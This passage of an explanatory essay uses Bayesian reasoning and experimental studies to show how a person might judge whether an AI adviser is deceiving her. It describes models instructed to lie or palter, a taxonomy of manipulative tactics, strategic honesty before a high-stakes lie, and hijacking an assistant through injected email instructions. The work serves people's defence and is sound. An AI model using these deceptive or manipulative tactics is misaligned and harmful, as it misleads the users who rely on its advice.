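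The average changes in belief support the pessimists, because GPT-4o moved people about as far towards the conspiracy theories as away from them. But in the first study, large changes were more common among people who heard the case against a theory. Of these people, 16 per cent moved their rating at least 40 points away from belief, while 7 per cent of those who heard the case for a theory moved at least that far towards it. The false case for a theory tended to persuade people that it might have some truth to it, while the true case against it more often persuaded them to abandon it.

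The truth also had an advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. The case for the theory had much weaker effects, with no statistically significant increase for any of the four models. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake, although these participants never published anything.

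In their third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. This gave the case against the theories a larger advantage. That case remained about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11 points, while the case for the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the second study. Part of the reason is that in about 15 per cent of conversations the model did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts.

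When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent as large as before. Few of its claims were false, but it could still mislead people with true ones, a practice researchers call paltering. Even in the second study, where the model was free to lie, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about the same as the average. The treasurer may therefore reach a false conclusion even if she checks every statement her assistant makes and finds them all true.

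The fourth study tested four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to argue for the conspiracy theories.

| Model | Average change in belief | False claims among those supporting its side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
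| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief in it fell. Among the other three models, the one with the fewest false claims was the most persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini tried to argue for the theory less often than the other two. Still, the result fits the evidence on paltering and suggests that a model does not have to lie constantly to mislead people effectively.

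The truth therefore seems to have an advantage mainly when something restrains the speaker or somebody corrects the falsehood afterwards. The listener's own judgement during the conversation helps much less. A persuasive case from the assistant therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the treasurer, and she should stay near her original 5 per cent however convincing she finds it. Unlike the participants, who could hardly investigate secret plots in five minutes, she can check the bank account with the supplier.

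## How much should an accusation against the AI count?

The treasurer's own impression of the assistant is weak evidence, but her colleague may know something that she doesn't. A third party's warning can end the truth default, so his accusation will probably make her suspicious. How suspicious she should be depends on how much more likely he is to accuse the assistant if it is deceiving her than if it isn't.

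### What one accusation is worth

Suppose the colleague would call the assistant a liar in 80 per cent of the cases in which it was deceiving her and in 20 per cent of all other cases. The figures are invented. They give his accusation a likelihood ratio of 4, and from the treasurer's prior of 5 per cent the sum is:

1/19 × 4 = 4/19, or a probability of 4/23, about 17 per cent

Out of 1,000 warnings from the assistant, only 50 would be deceptive. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time would accuse it over 40 of these and over 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of his 230 accusations would be correct.

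A second colleague who is equally reliable and reaches the same conclusion independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 19, a probability of about 46 per cent. If she is only repeating what the first colleague told her, the probability stays at 17 per cent. Many real cases fall in between. For example, both colleagues may have read the same article about dishonest chatbots, so that once one makes the accusation, the other would join in 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. The second colleague's agreement then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, raising the probability from 17 to 24 per cent. The treasurer should therefore ask each accuser how they know before counting their accusation.

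Silence can also be evidence, but only if the colleague examined the warning. If the colleague did so and had no complaint, the ratio would be 20 to 80, or one quarter, and the chance of deception would fall to a little over 1 per cent.

An accuser's motives and access to evidence can matter more than the number of accusers. In the table, the rates for the person judging by tone are averages that Bond and DePaulo calculated from many researchers' experiments on lies between humans. The other rates are illustrative. Each row starts from a prior of 5 per cent.

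| Accuser | Accuses if the AI is deceiving | Accuses if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of deception afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague in the example | 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |
| Someone judging by tone alone | 47% | 39% | 1.2 | 6% |
| Someone who wants the payment to go through | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 7% |
| Manager who recommended buying the assistant | 40% | 4% | 10 | 34% |
| Administrator who has read its instructions | 80% | 2% | 40 | 68% |

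The manager would miss more than half of the deceptions, but his accusation counts for more than the colleague's because he has a reason to keep quiet and rarely accuses the assistant falsely. By contrast, someone who wants the payment made would often call the assistant a liar whether or not it had lied. An accusation can even be evidence in the assistant's favour. If a man claiming to be the supplier's accountant rings to say that the payment software is lying, he may be the fraudster, who would be most likely to call when the warning was true.

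The prior probability of deception matters as much as who makes the accusation. The colleague's accusation would raise the chance of deception to about 44 per cent for the seller's chatbot and to about 62 per cent for the unknown agent.

People also call honest mistakes lies. A colleague who learns that the supplier really did change banks may say the assistant lied, when he only has evidence that it was wrong. His discovery matters a great deal for the payment, but it is weak evidence that the assistant has a hidden objective.

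### Accusations that name the tactic

An accurate accusation can protect people well if it comes during the conversation. Smith and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with DISARM, a chat interface that tells users when and how an AI is manipulating them. In their experiment, 488 American adults asked an AI for advice on one of eight topics, such as overwork or whether to trust companies with personal data. The AI, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Before each reply, it wrote a plan in which it could choose one of 17 manipulative tactics, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and one of five hidden incentives.

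After the AI's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Every reply that used a tactic, including the earlier ones, carried a tag naming the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on a reply to see the phrase in question, the name of the tactic, how it might work on them and the incentive behind it. The other 250 talked to the same AI without any labels.

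Participants sent between seven and ten messages. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a statement the AI was trying to convince them of. Their belief rose by an average of 15.3 points without labels and 3.3 points with them, a 78 per cent smaller increase.

The labels reduced people's trust in the AI's good intentions more than their plans to follow its advice. On a seven-point scale, trust in its intentions averaged 5.02 without labels and 3.51 with them, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. The intention to act on at least some of its advice averaged 4.24 without labels and 3.23 with them, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations. Some participants apparently lost trust in the adviser but still planned to use part of its advice. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a manipulative adviser can also say useful things.

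An accusation may count for less when it comes late. At the end of the experiment, the researchers told everyone about the AI's hidden incentive. Intended reliance in the group without labels then fell to 3.63, still higher than the 3.23 the labelled group had reported before being told. If the treasurer's colleague speaks up only after she has accepted the assistant's account, she may correct her view less than if he had interrupted.

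However, DISARM's accusations were far more reliable than any colleague's could be, because its labels came from the AI's own plan. Smith and colleagues designed it this way to measure the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of detection. When two of the researchers labelled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that classified the same replies scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against the researchers' labels, barely better than chance. If two researchers who know the list of tactics often disagree about which replies use them, a colleague glancing at the treasurer's screen is unlikely to do better.

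The experiment also had no honest adviser, so participants never saw one falsely accused. A participant who believed every label would have been as well protected as one who weighed each label carefully. In interviews about an early version of the interface, none of 12 people rejected a label outright, but they may not have checked the labels against the text and might have accepted wrong ones just as readily.

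### Warnings about AI in general

A warning can also work without any detection of manipulation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short text explaining that language models sometimes make honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In the first of two studies, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI always tried to change the participant's view. Some participants in the second study also read which side it had been told to take.

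Across both studies, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48 per cent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 per cent. Without a warning, the change was modest, at about 8 points out of 100. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change by about 2 points. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

In the second study, the more specific warning reduced the change in attitude by 3.5 points and the general warning reduced it by 3.2, a difference that was far from statistically significant. Under Bayes' rule, we would expect a larger gap, because a general warning applies to every language model and can at most correct a person's prior, while the specific one disclosed what this particular AI had been told to do. People may have treated a reminder that AI can manipulate as an accusation against the AI in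 front of them. Or the specific warning may have told them little they couldn't see for themselves, because the AI argued against the original view of everyone who held a clear one. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

Other warnings have had less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three warning banners with no banner in an experiment with 2,610 people. A banner that only identified the system as an AI made no significant difference to how people saw it. The two that warned of sycophancy lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far people followed the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI tried to influence which book shoppers chose. Labels modelled on those in online shops didn't seem to make this influence clear.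 When the researchers later explained it in full, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, whether or not they had seen the labels.

By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosure reduced persuasion when it revealed the chatbot's intent. Before a conversation about a public policy, some of its British participants saw a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including an instruction to conceal its goal. People therefore seem to resist more when they learn that an AI is trying to change their minds than when they learn only that it is an AI. The sycophancy banners fit this pattern less well, since they did describe a fault in the adviser. One possible reason is that a sycophantic AI tells people what they already think, so they have nothing to resist.

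A change in trust also doesn't reliably predict a change in behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, disclosure often changed people's opinion of AI-generated content more readily than it changed what they selected or shared. Even if the colleague's accusation makes the treasurer wary, she may still do what the assistant told her to.

### Do warnings sharpen judgement or only lower trust?

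Halving an AI's influence is good only if the AI is misleading people. Suppose a warning made the treasurer half as likely to follow any advice, honest or not. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice she would otherwise have followed, 50 deceptive and 950 honest, she would now reject 25 deceptive pieces and 475 honest ones. If the warning instead helped her tell deceptive advice from honest advice, most of what she rejected would be deceptive.

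Neither DISARM nor the general-warning studies can separate these effects, because every AI in them was trying to steer the participant. Orchinik and Rand found that trust in generative AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which was not statistically significant, and they take this as a sign that the protection was at least partly targeted. This is weak evidence, because people could keep their general opinion of AI and still discount a sound argument from an honest system because they had just read a warning. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings can make people more discerning without making them more sceptical of everything.

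Research on deception between humans suggests that suspicion mostly lowers trust. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) writes that suspicion makes people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths, and that the two changes roughly cancel out. He was responding to a study by Marielle Stel and colleagues, in which distrustful participants judged honest people to be more deceitful than liars. Stel and colleagues attributed this to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts that the result will hold up, because signs such as averted eyes are uninformative, and accuracy would fall far below chance only if the signs reliably pointed in the wrong direction.

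The gains and losses cancel out only when lies and truths are equally common. Where lies are rare, more suspicion would make the treasurer less accurate overall, although it could still be worthwhile if missing a lie did far more harm than rejecting a truth.

Levine is more hopeful about suspicion that leads people to examine what someone has said. People judge honesty much better when they can compare a statement with known facts, consider the speaker's motives and look for evidence. An accusation that the assistant "always lies" gives the treasurer nothing specific to check. If the colleague instead says that the bank never flagged the payee this morning, she can check whether he is right.

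### When an AI makes the accusation

Researchers have also studied how people treat accusers by having an AI accuse humans of lying. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and used the statements to train a lie-detection algorithm. Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They earned £0.50 for a correct judgement, and knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

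Without the algorithm, participants called only 19 per cent of statements lies. Their accusations were right 41 per cent of the time, not significantly different from guessing. The algorithm classified 67 per cent of statements correctly. It flagged 81 per cent of the lies, but also 47 per cent of the truths, so its accusations had a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Even the treasurer's imaginary colleague, with a ratio of 4, is therefore a much better judge than the participants or the algorithm.

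Participants who received the algorithm's verdict without asking for it accepted 87 per cent of its judgements that a statement was truthful, but only 40 per cent of its accusations. Those who paid £0.05 for the verdict followed 85 per cent of its accusations. When the algorithm was optional, just under a third of participants asked for it. This still raised the share of statements that people called lies from 19 to 32 per cent, but accuracy remained close to chance.

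The people who asked for a verdict were not simply keener to accuse. When the researchers refused every request in another group, those who had asked made accusations in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that most people who receive a verdict they did not want ignore it completely. If 30 per cent of people followed accusations 85 per cent of the time and the rest accused at their usual rate of about 20 per cent, the overall rate would be about 40 per cent, as observed. The match is suggestive, but other mixtures of people could produce the same total.

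People can also resist an AI's accusation when it is made confidently. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people true and false accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. Participants learned that the detector was right either 54 or 89 per cent of the time, then gave their own verdicts, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). When the detector called an account a lie, participants' ratings were on average 17 points closer to "true" than the detector's if it was the more accurate one, and 22 points closer if it was the less accurate one. The gap grew as the accusations became more confident.

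Part of this pattern could come from the scale. A very confident accusation sits close to 0, so anyone who gives a middling answer will be far from it, even if the accusation influenced them. But confident verdicts of truth left just as much room for disagreement, and how far people deviated from those hardly varied with confidence. So people probably are somewhat reluctant to accept accusations. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to the social cost of wrongly calling someone a liar, and partly to people's exaggerated faith in their own ability to detect lies.

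Participants made the more accurate detector's verdicts worse by changing them. The detector rated a randomly chosen true account above a randomly chosen false one 90 per cent of the time, while participants who saw its verdicts did so 76 per cent of the time. But their caution might have served them better in everyday life. About half of the accounts in the experiment were lies. If only one in 20 were, a detector that was right 89 per cent of the time about both lies and truths would still be wrong in about 70 per cent of its accusations. For von Schenk and colleagues' algorithm, the figure would be about 92 per cent.

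These results may not apply to the treasurer, because the roles are reversed. Her accuser is a person and the accused is software, which loses no bonus and feels no shame if she believes the accusation. She may find it socially harder to reject the accusation, since she would have to tell a colleague to his face that she trusts the software more than him. She might therefore accept an accusation more easily than the participants did. Her colleague may also accuse more freely, because few people will blame him for being unfair to a program. If so, accusations against an AI would be more common and less informative than accusations against a person. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

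### What a false accusation costs

A false accusation against an AI adviser can harm the person who needed its advice. If the treasurer ignored every warning over which her colleague accused the assistant, she would reject 190 honest warnings for every 40 deceptive ones. If half of those honest warnings concerned real fraud, she would let 95 fraudulent payments through. She should still listen to him, because an accusation that raises the chance of deception from 5 to 17 per cent may well justify a phone call to the bank, but it would be a poor reason to treat the warning as false.

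Distrust can also spread to systems that nobody has accused. In the DISARM experiment, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind. After the researchers revealed the hidden incentive, the average had fallen from 4.61 to 4.18 among people who had seen labels, but only from 4.60 to 4.54 among those who had not. These people had dealt with a manipulative AI, but if a false accusation had the same effect, the treasurer would become warier of honest assistants without having avoided any deception.

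## How much should a past deception count?

The treasurer's one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on her colleague is her memory of the assistant misleading her last month. It told her that a supplier had moved, and the supplier later told her it hadn't. Researchers use the term ground-truth feedback for learning from an outside source whether advice was correct. Without such feedback, people seem to learn very little from an adviser's record.

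### What people learn from an adviser's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people AI advisers with good, mixed and terrible records. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question asks whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Participants got about half the answers right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie.

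In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Whatever its record, it agreed with the participant in two of the four, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it took their side. In the fifth conversation it argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to the adviser's answer. The table shows the results. "Feedback" means that participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

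| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Switched after a perfect record | After a half-right record | After an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, participant sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
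| 4: AI, participant mostly sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human, participant mostly sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The 61 per cent in the first row is hard to explain as good judgement. These participants had just seen the adviser exposed as wrong four times in a row. They had learned something, because by the fourth conversation it persuaded only 35 per cent of those who disagreed with it. But they felt least sure about the fifth question, and many went back to the adviser when they knew little themselves. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

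Bayes' rule suggests how many should have switched. Suppose a participant starts with no idea how accurate the adviser is and treats every level of accuracy as equally likely. After four errors in four attempts, she should expect it to be right one time in six. If she is 60 per cent sure of her own answer, which is about how sure these participants were, the adviser's disagreement should make her surer:

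60/40 × 5 = 7.5, or a probability of about 88 per cent

So she should have kept her answer. Those who switched lost little, though, because the researchers had decided at random whether the adviser's fifth answer would be right.

Without feedback, the record made no measurable difference. The 38 and 48 per cent in the third experiment are not significantly different, and this experiment is the better test because the researchers assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not. (About half of them saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. With feedback, 25 per cent followed the hint after a perfect record and 6 per cent after an always-wrong one.)

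People without feedback noticed some bad arguments. In the first conversation of the second experiment, the adviser persuaded 88 per cent of the people who disagreed with its true answers and 54 per cent of those who disagreed with its false ones. Yet people who had resisted its false answers were no warier of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The treasurer might have reacted the same way if she had merely found the story about the new address odd, but the supplier's denial gave her a firmer reason to change her opinion of the assistant.

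In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Nobody told them which, but 94 per cent of those with the AI guessed correctly. Over all five conversations, people advised by the AI ended up with its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those advised by a human. This gap appeared in the first conversation, before either adviser had a record. Trust in the AI therefore started high, and feedback mainly reduced trust in advisers that had been wrong.

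An adviser's record mattered a great deal when the adviser was an AI, but hardly at all when it was a human. Perhaps people expect a machine to behave consistently and so treat its past as a better guide. But the human advisers also explained correct answers badly, making false statements in 35 per cent of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A participant who heard that might reasonably give the adviser little credit for being right.

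People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who said they knew the subject were not. The AI succeeded more often when it flattered the participant in its first message, though the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

The participants answered quiz questions in a single session and earned nothing for right answers. The treasurer has more to lose and months of experience, so she may learn faster than they did. But she gets less feedback, because nobody tells her each day which answers were correct.

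### Mistake or lie?

After the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The average ratings were 5.7 for error and 5.9 for instruction when the adviser was always wrong, and 4.9 for both when it was right half the time. People could tell that the advice was bad, but not whether the cause was error or instruction. The model was following instructions, and it could answer the questions correctly without them.

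The cause matters because mistakes and lies recur in different situations. If the assistant misread an old file last month, the treasurer should expect more mistakes with old files, and a long run of correct answers would be a good reason to trust it again. If it lied, she should expect another lie wherever the same goal is at stake, even on an easy question, and its accuracy on other matters would give her little reason to trust it there.

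Research on humans suggests that people treat mistakes and deceptions differently when they know which one they are dealing with. The psychologist Peter Kim and his colleagues distinguish violations of competence from violations of integrity. Even a skilled accountant sometimes makes an arithmetic error, so people can infer little about her skill from one error. But a single case of falsifying the accounts seems to reveal her character, because an honest accountant is not supposed to do that even once.

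*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, summarises an experiment in which participants judged a job candidate who had done something wrong in a previous job. If the fault was one of competence, taking the blame helped somewhat, for example by admitting ignorance of a law. If the fault was one of integrity, blaming someone else helped, such as a boss who had applied pressure.

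If an AI assistant lied because its operator told it to, that excuse should not reassure anyone. The instruction is probably still there, and it is the best reason to expect another lie. A person who lied under pressure from a boss, by contrast, may be honest in a new job.

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied how trust between humans recovers. Participants could give money to a partner, the money grew, and the partner decided how much to return. When the partner had only kept too much, trust recovered after a series of fair returns. When he had also deceived participants about what he would do, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and the same series of fair returns.

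Whether an AI deserves the same lasting distrust depends on why it lied. To add a record to the earlier formula for the prior, the treasurer multiplies her guess about each possible situation by KnownLieBench's rate of lying in that situation. For an ordinary assistant caught in one lie, this gives:

order to lie: 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069

reason, but no order: 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.0100

neither: 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095

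Dividing each result by their total gives new probabilities of 26, 38 and 36 per cent. The chance that its next statement of this sort is a lie is then:

0.69 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.38 + 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.28

The table gives the results for the three advisers discussed earlier. The third column is for a false statement that could be a lie or a mistake, on the assumption that every adviser makes honest mistakes in a further 5 per cent of cases.

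| Adviser | Chance of a lie with no record | After one false statement of unknown cause | After one proven lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 3% | 11% | 28% |
| Seller's chatbot | 16% | 30% | 34% |
| Unknown agent | 29% | 52% | 57% |

If the false statement turns out to be an honest mistake, the chance of a lie goes back to the figure in the second column, although the adviser now looks less competent. Finding out the cause is most useful with an ordinary assistant like the treasurer's, because it would move her estimate from 11 per cent to either 3 or 28. She could ask the administrator whether the supplier's file contained a wrong address at the time. She would learn less by checking the unknown agent, because a false statement from it was probably a lie anyway.

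### What is an apology worth?

*Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) reports a Georgia Tech experiment on what happens when a robot apologises for a lie. Participants drove a friend to hospital in a simulation. A robot assistant warned them of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit, but there were no police. When participants asked why it had given them false information, some robots admitted the deception and apologised, in some cases with an emotional plea or an explanation. Others said only that they were sorry, or did not apologise at all.

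None of the apologies fully restored trust. A plain "I am sorry" that did not mention lying worked best. Among the apologies that admitted the lie, the one with an explanation worked best. The plain apology probably did better because people assume a robot's false statement is a malfunction until the robot tells them otherwise, which fits the ratings Jones and colleagues collected. If so, people trust an adviser more when it leaves out the fact they most need to know, that it lied. However, the robot had lied to keep the driver safe, and people might be less forgiving of a lie that served somebody else.

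Most other experiments on trust repair concern mistakes, and they show that an apology can change behaviour without giving people a good reason to trust. Robinette and colleagues ran a simulated office evacuation and analysed data from 319 participants. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. Then a fire alarm went off, and the participant had 30 seconds to follow the robot or find another way out. The robot was followed by 71 per cent of participants it had led directly, compared with 24 per cent of those it had led by the roundabout route.

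An apology or a promise made immediately after the detour did not significantly help. When the robot apologized or made the promise during the emergency, as it asked participants to follow, people followed it about as often as they followed a robot that had made no mistake. Telling participants that its exit was closer also worked, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one, and nobody checked. This unsupported claim made up for the earlier failure in a situation where participants' lives were supposed to depend on the choice.

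People also respond to the form of an apology. In an experiment with 164 people, reported in University of Michigan's *Robots who goof. Can we trust them again?* (2021), a robot picked the wrong boxes in a virtual warehouse and then apologised, denied the error, explained it or promised to do better. Explanations improved its perceived honesty the most. But *AI Apology* (2024), a review of the research, finds only partial support for explanations and no consensus. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises several later experiments. In one, blaming outside factors worked best and blaming a lack of integrity worked worst. In another, a robot kept making mistakes and no strategy returned trust to its original level, though people may have had too little time to recover between mistakes.

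For the treasurer, an apology has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an honest assistant would apologise for last month's error and so would a deceptive one that wanted to keep her trust. Many language models also apologise to almost anyone who complains. She would learn more if the administrator corrected the supplier's file or removed an instruction, because she could check the change.

### Telling the truth until it matters

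A good record can also mislead. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who has to decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy with opposed interests. After each decision she learns whether it told the truth. An enemy that lies exposes itself and loses its influence, so a lie is worthwhile only if:

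gain from the lie now > gain from still being believed later

The enemy does better to tell the truth and build a reputation when little is at stake, but it can gain by using that reputation to lie when the stakes are high.

Suppose the assistant has made 20 true statements about small payments. If the treasurer only doubts its competence, this is good news. Say that she thinks it equally likely to be a good assistant, right 95 per cent of the time, or a poor one, right 80 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of the good assistant is:

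0.95²⁰ / 0.80²⁰ = 0.358 / 0.0115, or about 31

The chance that she has a good assistant rises from 50 to 97 per cent. But if she doubts its honesty, her estimate should depend on how often a strategic liar would have told the truth about the same small payments. If it would have done so every time, like an honest assistant, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and her 5 per cent estimate that it is a strategic liar does not change. If it would have slipped and lied 1 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, and her estimate falls from 5 to 4 per cent.

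People often miss this difference. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) tested a game based on Sobel's model in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*. In each of 20 rounds, a sender told a receiver whether a hidden number was 0 or 1. The receiver then chose any value between 0 and 1. Receivers earned more the closer this value was to the hidden number, and human senders earned more the further away it was. In the main version, one sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. Receivers learned after every round whether the message had been true.

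If a sender has not lied so far, the probability that it lies in the current round is:

(1 − α) × Q × p / ((1 − α) × Q + α)

Here α is the share of senders that are always honest, Q is the probability that a dishonest sender would have told the truth in every earlier round, and p is the probability that such a sender lies now. If α is 0.2 and every dishonest sender waits until the fifth round to lie, then Q and p both equal 1 in that round, and the receiver should expect an 80 per cent chance of a lie.

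A receiver might know that human senders lie half the time overall and assume that this rate holds in every round. For her, Q after four true messages is 1/16 and p is 1/2, so she puts the chance of a lie at only 10 per cent. Ettinger and Jehiel found that their results fit best if about three-quarters of participants reasoned in this coarse way.

Roughly 27 per cent of senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, the important one. They earned more than other dishonest senders because receivers trusted them too much in that round. In the published version, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) add that most receivers showed no special caution in the important round if they had not yet caught a lie. The tactic was about as common when that round counted ten times as much. It fell to 5 per cent when the game ended straight after the important round, a drop their theory doesn't explain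 well.

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues shows something similar with an AI. One adviser was right the first four times, then argued against a correct answer that participants were, on average, 95 per cent sure of. Of the participants who received feedback, 67 per cent gave up the correct answer, compared with 38 per cent of those who did not. Feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to this one. The researchers chose when the adviser would lie, so the experiment does not measure how often an AI would behave this way.

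An AI could follow the pattern without planning anything. If a shop tells its chatbot to refuse refunds above £500, the chatbot will be honest about small refunds and dishonest about large ones, even if it remembers no earlier conversations. A customer who has received several small refunds would see the same record that Sobel's enemy builds on purpose.

True statements are much stronger evidence of honesty when a lie would have benefited the operator. Suppose the seller's chatbot has told the truth in 20 disputes where an honest answer cost the seller money. With the rates from KnownLieBench, the chance of a lie in the next similar dispute falls from 16 to about 1 per cent, because an adviser that lies a quarter of the time has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of telling the truth 20 times in a row. The treasurer should therefore look for times when the assistant told her something its operator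 would have preferred to hide, and check whether the sums involved were similar to the one now at stake.

### When the model, its instructions or its operator change

During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. As Ettinger and Jehiel recount, the Germans kept the transmitters running and sent Moscow accurate information, apparently so that Moscow would believe a false message at a decisive moment. The good record belonged to the spies, but whoever held the transmitter could use it. (The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's captured leader managed to warn Moscow.)

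An AI adviser's record can change hands in the same way. The name and chat window may stay the same while a company replaces the model, rewrites its instructions or sells the product. An attacker who plants instructions in an email also takes over whatever trust the assistant has earned, even if only for one conversation.

Whether an AI deceives can depend more on its instructions than on the model. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, the same GPT-4.5 was always right with some participants and always wrong with others, only because it was told to argue for different answers. A participant who concluded from this that GPT-4.5 was a good or bad model would have been wrong. KnownLieBench also found that several models lied much more often when ordered to deceive.

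The signs of deception can also change when the model does. Jones and colleagues had to replace GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 for the fourth experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had flattered participants in 40 per cent of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in 8 per cent. When arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84 per cent of conversations, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4.5, and both models made outright false statements in almost all such conversations. GPT-4.5 had also sometimes conceded that the participant was right, which GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. A user who had learned to treat flattery as a warning sign would have missed most of GPT-5's false arguments.

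When the treasurer doesn't know whether anything has changed, she can average two estimates:

new estimate = c × (estimate with the record) + (1 − c) × (estimate without it)

Here c is the probability that whatever caused last month's false statement is still in place. Suppose she has proved the statement was a lie, and the software company has since announced a new model. If she puts c at 50 per cent, the figures for an ordinary assistant give 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 3, or about 15 per cent.

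The right value for c depends on the cause. If the old model misread files, a new one may well read them better. If the old model learned during training to get payments stopped, a new one may not have learned the same thing, although a developer that repeats the training may repeat the fault. But if the operator told the old model to lie, a new one will probably receive the same instruction, so she should keep c close to 100 per cent until somebody shows her that the instruction is gone.

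## Is pressure from the AI a sign that it is lying?

The treasurer's AI assistant gave her ten minutes to stop the payment. A fraudster might set that deadline to leave her no time to think, but an honest assistant might set it because the bank can't recall the money once it has left. Pressure can be good evidence that an AI wants someone to do something in particular, but it is weaker evidence that what the AI says is false.

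### Kinds of pressure

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, list 17 manipulative tactics in a taxonomy called PUPPET, later used for the DISARM labels. Eight of the tactics work on emotions: fear or threats, guilt, shame, flattery, anger, hope, pity, and gaslighting (making people doubt their own perception). Four work on attention: presenting one option as the default, describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss, claiming that something is scarce, and asking for a small commitment before a large one. The other five use social norms, by appealing to authority, popularity, group loyalty, the prestige of admired people or the fear of falling behind one's peers. Urgency is classed under scarcity.

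The table applies the most familiar kinds to the treasurer. The examples are invented.

| Kind of pressure | What the assistant might tell her | When an honest assistant might say it |
|---|---|---|
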